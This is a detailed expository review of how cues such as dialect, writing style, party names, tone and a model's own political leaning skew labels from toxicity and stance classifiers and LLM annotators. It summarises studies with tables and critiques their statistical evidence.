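Even these small gaps may be mostly noise. If the 339 AAE tweets are spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each gap depends on about 56 of them. A model that labels 80% of tweets correctly in both dialects would show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance, as large as the one measured for GPT-3.5. The dialect labels may also be unreliable, since one tweet that the detector classified as AAE contains "guess wat" and "with u", which could be anybody's texting shorthand. The experiment makes a large dialect effect in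 these models unlikely, but it is too small to detect a modest one.

### Writing style in stance labels

Dubreuil and colleagues found stronger effects for text complexity. They measured it with the Flesch reading-ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Earlier research found that readability correlates with social status on social media, so a model that relies on text complexity may treat people differently by class or education. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, a text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores 87 (easy), while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 29 (very difficult).

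The largest gap concerned marijuana, one of four topics in a set of posts from a debating website. Among posts that opposed marijuana, most of the models recognised the stance of simply written posts less often than that of other posts. For Mistral the gap reached 0.4, which would mean, for example, recognising 80% of the other posts but only 40% of the simple ones. A researcher using such a model might conclude that less educated people favour marijuana more than they do.

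This gap is also based on few posts. The dataset has 626 posts on marijuana, and 29% of them oppose it. About a tenth of the posts on all topics are simply written, so if marijuana posts follow that pattern, only about 20 are both simply written and opposed to marijuana. A gap of 0.4 would be unlikely to occur by chance with 20 posts, but the true gap could easily be 0.2 or 0.6.

Other patterns were less consistent. Mistral, FLAN and GPT-3.5 tended to label complex posts as favouring Barack Obama, while Falcon did the reverse. GPT-3.5 and Llama too often labelled complex posts as opposing gay rights. No model showed much of a gap on abortion.

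The patterns that Dubreuil and colleagues call stereotypes may have another explanation. Simple posts against marijuana may be more sarcastic or less explicit, which would make their stance harder for any reader to recognise. A better test would be to rewrite the same argument in short and long sentences and check whether the label changes.

Dubreuil and colleagues report that Li and Zhang's *Pro-woman, anti-man?* (2024) found gender bias in the stance labels of BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study used generated sentences, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of gender but does not show how often the bias would change the label of a real post.

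### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Adding harmless examples worked for identity words, but a dialect has no short list of terms to balance. Xia and colleagues tried *adversarial training* instead. An encoder network turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From these numbers, one network predicts whether the tweet is toxic, and a second, the adversary, predicts whether it is in AAE. The researchers alternated between training the adversary and adjusting the rest of the system to minimise

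α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 50%)

If the adversary guesses dialect no better than chance, the numbers contain no dialect information it can use. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect.

On the 2018 dataset, the false positive rate for abusive language in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the 2017 dataset, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this increase to the shortage of harmless AAE tweets in the test portion. There were only 49, so the increase corresponds to about two more mistakes.

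The adversary's accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on one dataset and by 2 to 5 on the other, but it stayed well above chance. When training continued beyond a certain point, the classifier's accuracy at detecting toxicity collapsed.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several other ways to reduce bias in RoBERTa-large classifiers trained on the 2018 dataset. One method trained the classifier together with a second model whose only input was the dialect probabilities, then discarded the second model. This is meant to make the main classifier less likely to learn what the second model already supplies. Another method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to classify, since spurious cues often make a tweet easy to classify.

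A third method changed the labels. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

They then tested each version on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race.

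| Repair | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

The automatic methods did not reliably close the gap between Black and white authors. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives in AAE but slightly increased the ratio between the groups. One likely reason is that Black authors often do not write in AAE, so correcting for dialect affects only some of their tweets.

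Changing the labels worked best, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that better labels help more than more sophisticated training methods. The evidence for this is modest. Training on a random third of the tweets, with no correction for bias, gave a ratio of 1.60. The flagging rates also don't measure errors, because nobody labelled these tweets and the comparison assumes that both groups post equally toxic material. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the relabelling method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE.

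### What gets lost with the cue

Many of these cues carry meaning as well as information about a group. Swear words are the clearest example. When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on them, the false positive rate for tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90% because people also swear when they are being abusive.

Identity words pose a similar problem. One repair, which Garg and colleagues call "blindness" in their work on swap tests, hides identity terms from the classifier. This prevents it from wrongly flagging "I am a gay man" because of the word "gay". But hiding "queer" also removes the word that makes "That's only natural for a queer like you" an insult.

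Dialect can also change a post's literal meaning. In African American English, "he be hitting her" describes something that happens repeatedly, while "he hitting her" can describe a single occasion. A classifier that discards "be" loses this distinction between repeated violence and a single incident.

If a classifier's internal numbers contain no information about dialect, its predictions can't either, so it has to flag the same share of AAE tweets as of other tweets, a condition called demographic parity. In the 2018 test data, 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic. Suppose 30% of the other tweets were too. Any classifier that flagged both groups equally often would then contradict many of the labels. Some of those contradictions would be corrections if annotators had mislabelled harmless AAE tweets, but missed abuse if the dataset builders' search terms had simply brought in more abusive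 AAE tweets. Removing dialect information can't distinguish between these cases, so someone who understands the dialect has to check the labels first.

Even perfect knowledge of the dialect would not be enough to label every post correctly. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user addresses a Black user with the reclaimed form of the n-word. The word may be harmless between friends but racist abuse from a hostile stranger. The text can be identical in both cases, so no classifier that uses only the text can label both correctly.

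## Party names, topics and tone as cues

A party's name can make a vague sentence clear. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." A left-wing party that says this is probably promising help, while a right-wing party is probably promising restrictions. Whether a classifier should use the name depends on what its label is supposed to measure.

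### When a party name is evidence

When a researcher wants to know what a party thinks, the party's name should count for a lot if the text is vague and for little if it is clear. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of the Greens' statements on immigration are favourable, compared with 10% of those from the Freedom Party (FPÖ), Austria's radical right. If a vague sentence is equally common among favourable and unfavourable statements, the best estimate of the chance that it is favourable remains 80% for the Greens and 10% for the FPÖ. Now suppose the wording "Let refugees work from their first day here" is 100 times as common among favourable statements as among unfavourable ones. The chance rises to 99.8% for the Greens and 92% for the FPÖ.

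When the task is to classify what a sentence says, the party's name is not evidence. A vague sentence is unclear whoever wrote it, and a sentence favourable to refugees is still favourable in an FPÖ manifesto. This matters most to researchers who then compare parties. If the Greens turned against immigration, a classifier that relied on their name would understate the change.

A cue can override even a clear text. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. Agreement was 85% without a source and 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position, although someone who makes this statement evidently doesn't. The task was to rate agreement, not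 label stance, but a stance classifier that followed the same reasoning would mislabel dissidents.

### The Austrian party-cue experiments

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested how much party names influence human annotators. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed all party labels, and randomly added one of four party names or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for…" for one annotator and "We Social Democrats stand for…" for another. Ten annotators judged whether the statement itself conveyed a positive or negative stance on immigration, or was neutral or unclear.

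The Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points, mostly by making "neutral" less likely. The FPÖ's name made the labels more negative; the regression results show this clearly, although the paper's abstract seems to state the reverse. The names of the two mainstream parties, the centre-left SPÖ and the centre-right ÖVP, had no detectable effect. Annotators seemed to rely on the party name when a statement was ambiguous, which would be sensible if they had been asked about the party.

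Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement with each of the four names attached and with no name. The researchers repeated this ten times and used the majority label.

The table shows how each name changed the models' labels, in percentage points, compared with no name. The last two columns show how much the name multiplied the odds of a more positive label for the same statement, so 1 means no effect. These multipliers and the ÖVP percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

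| Name added | "Positive", models | "Negative", models | Odds, people | Odds, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 | × 2.9 | × 8.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −5.6 | × 1.0 | × 2.8 |
| ÖVP | −2 | +2 | × 0.9 | × 0.7 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | +17.2 | × 0.45 | × 0.06 |

The models labelled the same 200 statements positive almost 30 percentage points more often for the Greens than for the FPÖ. A researcher using these labels to compare the parties would report the gap as a difference in policy.

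*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, a preprint by Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), reports that the Greens' name affects models more than people (45.6 points against 22) after adjusting for differences between statements. The unadjusted average for models is lower, at 13.9 points, because it includes clear statements that no name would change. Based on the regression coefficients, GPT-3.5 would have a 14% probability of choosing "positive" for a middling statement without a name and 60% with the Greens' name.

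The models probably relied on party names more than people did, but it is hard to say how much more. Coefficients in this kind of regression grow when the labels contain less random variation, and a model is more consistent than ten different people. The evidence on centrist parties is also uneven. The SPÖ's name clearly affected the models more than the annotators, but the ÖVP's name had a small effect on the models, and the difference from the annotators is within the margin of error.

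Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic differences between parties when they repeated the test on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, which were mostly about less divisive issues. The effect apparently occurs only on issues where the parties have well-known positions. All four models are old as of December 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

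### Tone and topic in ideology labels

A warm or hostile tone towards a politician can be a cue to ideology, much like a party name. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examined this in 9,830 news articles from AllSides, a company whose experts label articles as left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 70B scored each article's tone towards its topics. Chatterjee estimated how much a more positive tone towards one topic shifts the ideology label, holding the topics and the tone towards other topics constant. She compared labels from the AllSides experts, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the experts' labels.

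An article that praises Donald Trump is more likely to be right-wing, so tone should have some effect on a model's labels. The test is whether models give tone more weight than experts do. With left coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, an increase of one standard deviation in positive tone towards Trump shifted the experts' labels by 0.043, equivalent to moving about 4 articles in 100 one step to the right. The shift was 0.106 for Llama, or about 11 articles in 100, and 0.045 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, almost the same as for the experts.

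Fine-tuning also raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 50 to 72. But a model with a higher score does not necessarily use tone more like humans do. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored lower than Llama (55), yet tone towards Trump affected its labels less.

On topics such as Trump, Barack Obama and healthcare, changes in tone moved all four sets of labels in the same direction. On a group of topics about elections and campaigns, a more positive tone moved both untuned models' labels to the right but had no significant effect on the labels from the experts or the fine-tuned model. This looks more like a shortcut by the untuned models, because being positive about an election has no obvious political direction.

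Llama both measured tone and supplied one set of ideology labels, which may have inflated its result. If it misclassified a sarcastic article as praise of Trump, that error could both raise the tone score and move the label to the right. This doesn't explain why the untuned GPT-4o-mini also gave tone too much weight. More generally, Chatterjee did not rewrite articles to change their tone and did not control for outlet. Right-wing outlets may praise Trump and also differ in other ways that affect the label.

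### Tone and target in stance labels

Tone is a less reliable guide to stance, since an angry post can support its target. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much tone misleads GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They also measured "target preference", a tendency to choose a particular stance for a particular person or topic regardless of the text.

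Their measure starts from recall, here the share of texts with a given stance that the model labels correctly. They divide the texts by tone (positive, neutral or negative) and calculate in each group

spread = √[(1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄)²]

where K is the number of stances, r_i is the recall for stance *i*, and r̄ is the average recall. Suppose that among posts with a negative tone, a model finds 90% of those against the target, 70% of those with no clear stance and 50% of those in favour. The spread is 16.3 points. The average spread over the three tones is the measure of tone bias. Dividing the texts by target instead gives the measure of target preference.

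On the 2016 tweet dataset by Mohammad and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a tone bias of 27.1 points and a target preference of 22.6, compared with 17.8 and 17.6 for Llama 2. Both models tended to label positive texts "for" and negative ones "against". Warning them that tone is a misleading cue reduced GPT-3.5's tone bias to 23.8 but raised Llama 2's to 19.2.

This measure can't separate bias from difficulty. Supportive posts with a negative tone are often indirect or sarcastic, so a careful human reader would miss more of them too. A low spread also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because a program that guesses at random finds the same share of every stance and so has a spread of about zero.

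Since instructions did not work, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first:

1. The LLM receives a text, a target and four worked examples, and returns a stance with its reasoning.
2. A small RoBERTa model, the calibrator, receives the text together with the LLM's answer and reasoning, and outputs the final stance. The LLM itself stays unchanged, so the method also works with models that researchers can use only through a company's interface.
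3. GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each training text. One changes the wording and tone but keeps the stance. The other changes as little as possible but reverses the stance.
4. Training adjusts the calibrator to minimise −log p(x) − log p(x₁) + log p(x₂). Here x is the original text, x₁ the version with the same stance and x₂ the reversed version. In each case, p is the probability that the calibrator gives to the original text's reference label.

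The earlier post "How many more cyclists have to die before these cowards build the bike lane?" is angry and supports the lane. The first new version could be "A bike lane would make this street lovely", which is cheerful but still supports the lane. The second could be "How many more shops have to close before these cowards scrap the bike lane?", which opposes the lane but keeps the original's anger and similar wording. A calibrator that relied on tone would label both angry posts "against", which is wrong for the original.

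The table shows the results on the 2016 tweets, where the training and test tweets are about the same targets. All versions use the same worked examples in the prompt.

| Version | Tone bias | Target preference | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 18.1 | 13.5 | 73.3 |
| with calibrator, original texts only | 12.9 | 11.8 | 70.4 |
| with calibrator and rewritten texts | 11.3 | 7.7 | 76.2 |
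| Llama 2 alone | 27.5 | 27.6 | 68.0 |
| with calibrator, original texts only | 15.4 | 12.1 | 71.6 |
| with calibrator and rewritten texts | 9.6 | 5.5 | 73.8 |

The rewritten texts clearly help, and without them the calibrator lowered GPT-3.5's score. But the method needs labelled posts, preferably about the researcher's own target. When Li and colleagues tested it on targets missing from the training tweets, GPT-3.5's score rose only from 71.5 to 72.5.

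### Swapping the target

Researchers can test for target preference more directly by changing the name in a sentence. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven models classify the sentiment towards the person named. The models were biased towards left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases.

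Maab, Hassan and Haider (2026), in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, changed the targets of politically loaded sentences from US news. One sentence calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult that sets itself against Christianity. GPT-4o wrote versions that replaced the name with a pronoun ("They") or a vague description ("The movement"), or swapped in a contrasting target, so that Christianity became the cult. Small Llama and Qwen models then labelled each version as biased or unbiased, and as left, centre or right.

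When a pronoun or vague description hid the target, Qwen-14B changed its left, centre or right label for 24.7% of sentences, but its "biased" or "unbiased" label for only 4.4%. Maab and colleagues conclude that judgements of ideology are fragile and judgements of bias relatively stable. The stability of the bias judgements is doubtful, because Qwen-14B's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 92% of the original sentences "biased", and a model that gives nearly every sentence the same label will rarely change that label when the wording changes.

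A change in the ideology label is not always a mistake. An attack on Black Lives Matter is probably right-wing, but an attack on "the movement" could come from anyone. Swapping the targets may well change the correct label too. Llama-8B's accuracy on ideology fell from 54% to 46% when the first target was swapped, but if its answers were scored against the original labels, some of those counted as errors were correct. A swap test of this kind needs new reference labels for the altered sentences.

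### The case for knowing the author

Hiding every cue also removes useful information. "I so love Biden" may be sincere or sarcastic, and a friend of the author would usually know which. Pendzel and Minkov (2025), in *Towards Author-informed NLP*, gave a classifier similar information about the author. They represented about 200,000 popular Twitter accounts as lists of 100 numbers, with similar lists for accounts that have the same followers. They then averaged the lists for the accounts a user follows to create a profile of that user. The classifier combined this profile, and in some versions a summary of the user's earlier tweets, with a fine-tuned BERT model's representation of the tweet being classified.

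Pendzel and Minkov found that author information improved the classifier's results on all five targets. Adding both the author's profile and earlier tweets raised macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.78 for Biden, from 0.63 to 0.75 for Bernie Sanders and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Covid-19 vaccination. The relative gains ranged from 4% to 21%. When they trained the classifier on one target and tested it on another, the gains ranged from 1.6% to 56%.

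The largest gains, on tweets about feminism and Hillary Clinton, are also the least certain, because each test set contained only about 50 tweets and a difference of ten points amounts to about five tweets. Pendzel and Minkov also removed all tweets without a clear stance, so their results don't show whether author information would lead a classifier to find opinions in neutral posts, the mistake one would most expect such information to cause.

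For Biden, the profile alone scored 0.80, better than any version that included the tweet. A classifier that receives only the profile is predicting what people who follow certain accounts tend to think, not measuring what the tweet says. This may be good enough for estimating the opinion of a large group, but it fails for people who disagree with their own side. Pendzel and Minkov estimate that Democrats made up 81% of the users who supported Biden and 52% of those who opposed him, so party affiliation was a misleading cue for about half of his critics.

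The profiles also carry information about gender, age, ethnicity, education and income, and supporters and opponents of most targets differed in some of these. Pendzel and Minkov warn that classifiers may learn stereotypes from them, and say that anyone using such profiles should tell users about the risks and get their consent. The danger is greater in moderation. Adding profiles raised the F1 score for detecting uncivil political tweets from 0.67 to 0.71, but it also means that two people can post the same words and only one gets flagged, because of the accounts they follow.

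### What to hide from the model

If the label is meant to describe the text, researchers should remove the author's name, party and handle before giving the post to the model. They should also remove the outlet's name, because it can affect the label. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the outlet's name shifts the ideology label of an unchanged article towards the outlet's reputation. The Austrian experiment showed that asking the model to ignore these cues is not enough.

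If the label should describe the author's opinion, it is legitimate to give the model context about the author, except for the variable by which the study will later compare groups. A researcher who wants to know whether Greens and Social Democrats differ on immigration has to hide the author's party from the model, even though showing it might make individual labels more accurate. Earlier messages in the same thread are usually safer context than the author's party because they help clarify what the post means.

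The target's name is harder to hide, because a model can't judge the stance towards Biden without knowing which person in the text is Biden. Elbouanani and colleagues partly solved this problem by replacing politicians' names with plausible fictional ones. The replacement works for "Biden gave a terrible speech", but not for a post that makes sense only to readers who know the politician's record.

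Anonymising posts has limits too. Yeste and colleagues collected 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and handles with placeholders. They kept the names of other politicians because many posts would have been meaningless without them. A keyword search still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders, for example because the author speaks for the government. A model could often use such clues to narrow down the author.

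Another reason for caution about showing names is that a name brings in what the model learned about a politician during training, which may be out of date by the time of the post. In the same study, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play voters with different values and react to each post with either no author or one of the three leaders named. The order in which left-wing, centrist and right-wing "voters" favoured the leaders matched every Spanish opinion survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. From 2025 the match weakened for right-wing respondents.

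Researchers can check whether party names affect their own model's labels with only a few hundred posts. They can have the model label each post with the true party named, with a different party named and with no party named, then count how many labels change. If the label should describe the text, every change that matches the named party's reputation is an error. If it should describe the author, changes on vague posts are acceptable, but a clear post should keep its label whichever party is named.

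## Whether a model's political leaning skews its labels

Even a post that mentions no politician, party or outlet may get a politically skewed label if the skew comes from the model. The argument for expecting this usually runs as follows:

1. LLMs lean towards one political side.
2. Their internal representations encode that leaning.
3. The leaning carries over when they classify texts.
4. Their labels are therefore politically skewed.

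The argument depends mostly on the claim that a model's political leaning carries over into its labels. A leaning could skew labels even if nobody found it inside the model, and a model that leans heavily in conversation could still apply a written rule equally to both sides.

It also matters whether an experiment examines a model's default or induced leaning. The *default* leaning is the one the model shows without special instructions. Researchers create an *induced* leaning by training the model further on partisan text or by telling it to answer as, say, a socialist. Induced leanings can be much stronger than default ones. If they change labels, then politics can affect classification, but researchers who give an ordinary model an ordinary prompt need to know whether its default leaning changes labels too.

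### Political questionnaires

Researchers often measure a model's politics with a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, presents 62 statements, such as one that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The model picks one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers add up to two scores between −10 and 10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

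The website does not publish its scoring formula. In a 2026 study, Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random answer sheets. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about predatory multinationals, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a single economic statement shifts the score by 1.11 points on average, so a few changed answers can move a model across the centre.

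The order of the answers can affect a model's score as much as the statements do. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on economics and 4.4 on the social scale, and a researcher who ran the test once would report that the model is authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues therefore also reversed the order of the answers and of the letters or numbers attached to them, so that a preference for one position or label would average out to zero. They tested each model with 300 combinations of language, instructions and format, covering 14 languages.

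The spread of the resulting scores has two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score and s is the exact prompt. The first part is how much the score varies when the same prompt is repeated, and the second is how much the average score varies between prompts. Suppose a model averages −3 with one prompt and −1 with another, with a variance of 2 around each average. The total variance is 2 + 1 = 3, and a single run of the test is one draw from that whole spread. Making the model give its most probable answer every time removes the first part. But Debevc and colleagues found that the total then stayed about the same in the larger models, because the wording of the prompt mattered more.

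Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In chat, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved every model variant 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction. The instruction seems to have made the models more willing to agree with some of the statements, including one in favour of astrology.

The language of a prompt can also change which side a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. When an issue involved countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. This is a concern when one model labels posts about the same conflict in two languages, although the study measured opinions, not labels. Other opinions were stable. For example, no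 prompting technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar.

A leaning remains after this averaging, at least in the larger models. The table shows how often a model's most probable answer was left-leaning on economic statements and libertarian on social ones. Random answers would give 50%.

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
|---|---|---|
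| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The smallest Gemma model scores near the centre of the political compass only because its answers have no consistent direction and cancel out. The largest one leans left-libertarian, but nearly three in ten of its answers point the other way. Telling the largest model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. The share of "strongly" answers on economics fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

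Larger models may not be more consistent in other settings. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on real posts by politicians from ruling and opposition camps, and found that neither larger size nor instruction tuning made the models' stances uniformly more consistent.

Some researchers let the models answer in their own words. A stance classifier usually then labels the answers as agreeing or disagreeing, so its errors can distort the measurement of a model's politics. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) first tried a classifier that an earlier study had used for this purpose. That classifier did poorly against the paper's own hand-made labels, so the team trained a new one on 1,320 answers.

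### Reading politics from a model's internal numbers

Each layer of an LLM turns the text it is processing into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A *linear probe* is a small separate classifier trained to predict something from that list. It is usually a logistic regression that uses these numbers in place of word counts. If a list held only the numbers 2 and −1, and training gave them the weights 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum would be 2 and the probability 88%. The weights define a direction, and texts further along it get a higher probability.

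Probes easily find political information in models, but models can use the same information differently. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One replied with party propaganda, one with facts and one with inventions, and the fourth avoided the question. Yet at every layer of all four models, a probe identified the question as politically sensitive with perfect accuracy.

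In Frank's control, probes also perfectly separated texts about food from texts about technology, which isn't evidence of bias. When each text is represented by thousands of numbers and there are only a hundred or so examples, some set of weights will almost always separate any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Testing the probe on new texts rules out this kind of chance separation, but a probe that passes shows only that the information is present in the model.

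That information may also describe the politics of the article rather than the model's own. A model that can label an article "left" or "right" must represent the article's politics somewhere, so a probe could find that representation whatever the model's own opinion. Xia, Tang and Li's correction for ideology labels also read a tweet's politics from the models' internal numbers. It made the labels more accurate, so the models may have held information about the tweets that their own labels did not reflect.

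*Steering* is a stronger test. The researcher changes the model's internal numbers along the political direction while the model runs and checks whether its output changes. Debevc and colleagues cite two such attempts from 2025, by Kim and others and by Gurgurov and others, and describe the results of steering and fine-tuning together as mixed. Success would show that the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that the model relies on it when labeling a post, because a strong push may produce internal states that never occur in normal use. To show that reliance, a researcher would have to remove the direction during classification and find that the errors on left-wing and right-wing posts shift relative to each other, while removing a random direction has no such effect.

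### Training a model on partisan text

The best-known evidence that a model's political leaning affects its labels comes from models that researchers made partisan on purpose. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues made four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained each one further on left-wing or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out potentially hateful material. They then fine-tuned the copies and the original on the same hate-speech examples, so any difference between the copies had to come from the partisan text or from chance.

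The extra training shifted the model's political leaning. RoBERTa can't produce conversational answers, so the researchers measured its leaning by having it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". Training on left-wing Reddit text moved its social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

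Overall balanced accuracy for hate-speech detection barely changed, ranging from 88.3 to 88.8 across the four copies, compared with 88.7 for the original. Differences appeared when Feng and colleagues scored each copy separately for each targeted group. The table shows results for six of the ten groups.

| Group under attack | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
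|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their numbers fit the first claim well but support the second less clearly. For attacks on men, one right-wing copy did best and the other did worst, and the left-wing copies did slightly better on average. All the gaps are also small. The left-wing copies lead by about 1.5 points in detecting attacks on Black people and trail by about 0.9 points for attacks on white people. The overall scores have a margin of error of 0.2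 to 0.4 points, and the margin for a single group should be wider because it rests on fewer posts.

The same copies were also trained to recognise misinformation. The left-wing copies were stricter with false stories from right-wing outlets and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-wing copies showed the opposite pattern. For example, the right-wing copies accepted a false story about Donald Trump's claims of record crime, and the left-wing copies accepted one about Bernie Sanders's comments on water prices in Flint.

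This is good evidence that partisan text can change who benefits from a classifier's accuracy, but weaker evidence that the opinions in that text cause the change. Left-wing forums may discuss racism more, which would give a model trained on them more examples of racist phrases and of people objecting to them. The model could then get better at detecting attacks on Black people, just as a model trained on medical text gets better at detecting diseases. Feng and colleagues suggest using this effect by training a detector of white supremacist posts on text from communities that criticise white supremacy.

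### Where ordinary models make their mistakes

If a model's default leaning skewed its labels, the same skew should appear in each set of texts it labels. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and seven open models of the same period, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used three American datasets, one of news articles and two of tweets, and coded each stance as left-leaning or right-leaning. For example, they coded support for Trump as right-leaning and support for Hillary Clinton as left-leaning. They scored the models separately on the 1,499 left-leaning and 2,606 right-leaning texts.

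The models did significantly better on one side in every dataset, but that side varied by dataset. There were no significant differences among the models or among the four prompts. Even the prompt that had the model reason about the text's political bias before deciding on the stance did not shrink the gap. Ng and colleagues conclude that the skew comes mainly from the data.

Their results fit that reading better than a political leaning. A left-wing bias common to all the models would have to favour the same side each time, but the gaps went in both directions. One of the gaps also has a mundane explanation. In the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected in 2016, every stance coded as right-leaning was "against" something (atheism, feminism, legal abortion, Clinton or concern about the climate), and every left-leaning stance was "for" something. A model that chose "against" too readily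 would seem better at recognising right-leaning stances, whatever its politics. The results don't rule out modest differences between models, though. The models' average gaps ranged from about 7 points in one direction to about 9 in the other, and with so few scores per model, even differences of that size were not statistically significant.

Ordinary models treat some targets unevenly. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's recall varies between stances on the same target and found relatively large variation for abortion, feminism, Trump and Clinton. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences and found a preference for left-wing politicians. Both skews appear by default, and the second has a clear direction. But neither result shows that models with stronger opinions produce more skewed labels. A model could also skew its labels because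 certain names tend to appear in hostile sentences in its training text, even if it has no leaning on taxes or abortion.

Errors in ideology labels seem to show political skew more directly, because each error is either too far left or too far right. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models label news articles as left, centre or right. The table shows the balance of the models' errors. A positive number means more errors towards the right, and 0.48 means 74 rightward errors for every 26 leftward ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant imbalance.

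| Topic (articles) | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections (4,232) | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.15* | 0.48* |
| Race and racism (421) | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration (1,136) | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12* | 0.23* |
| LGBT (282) | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | 0.27* |
| Abortion (251) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Three of the four models erred towards the right on elections and strongly towards the left on race, a pattern that a single political leaning can't easily explain.

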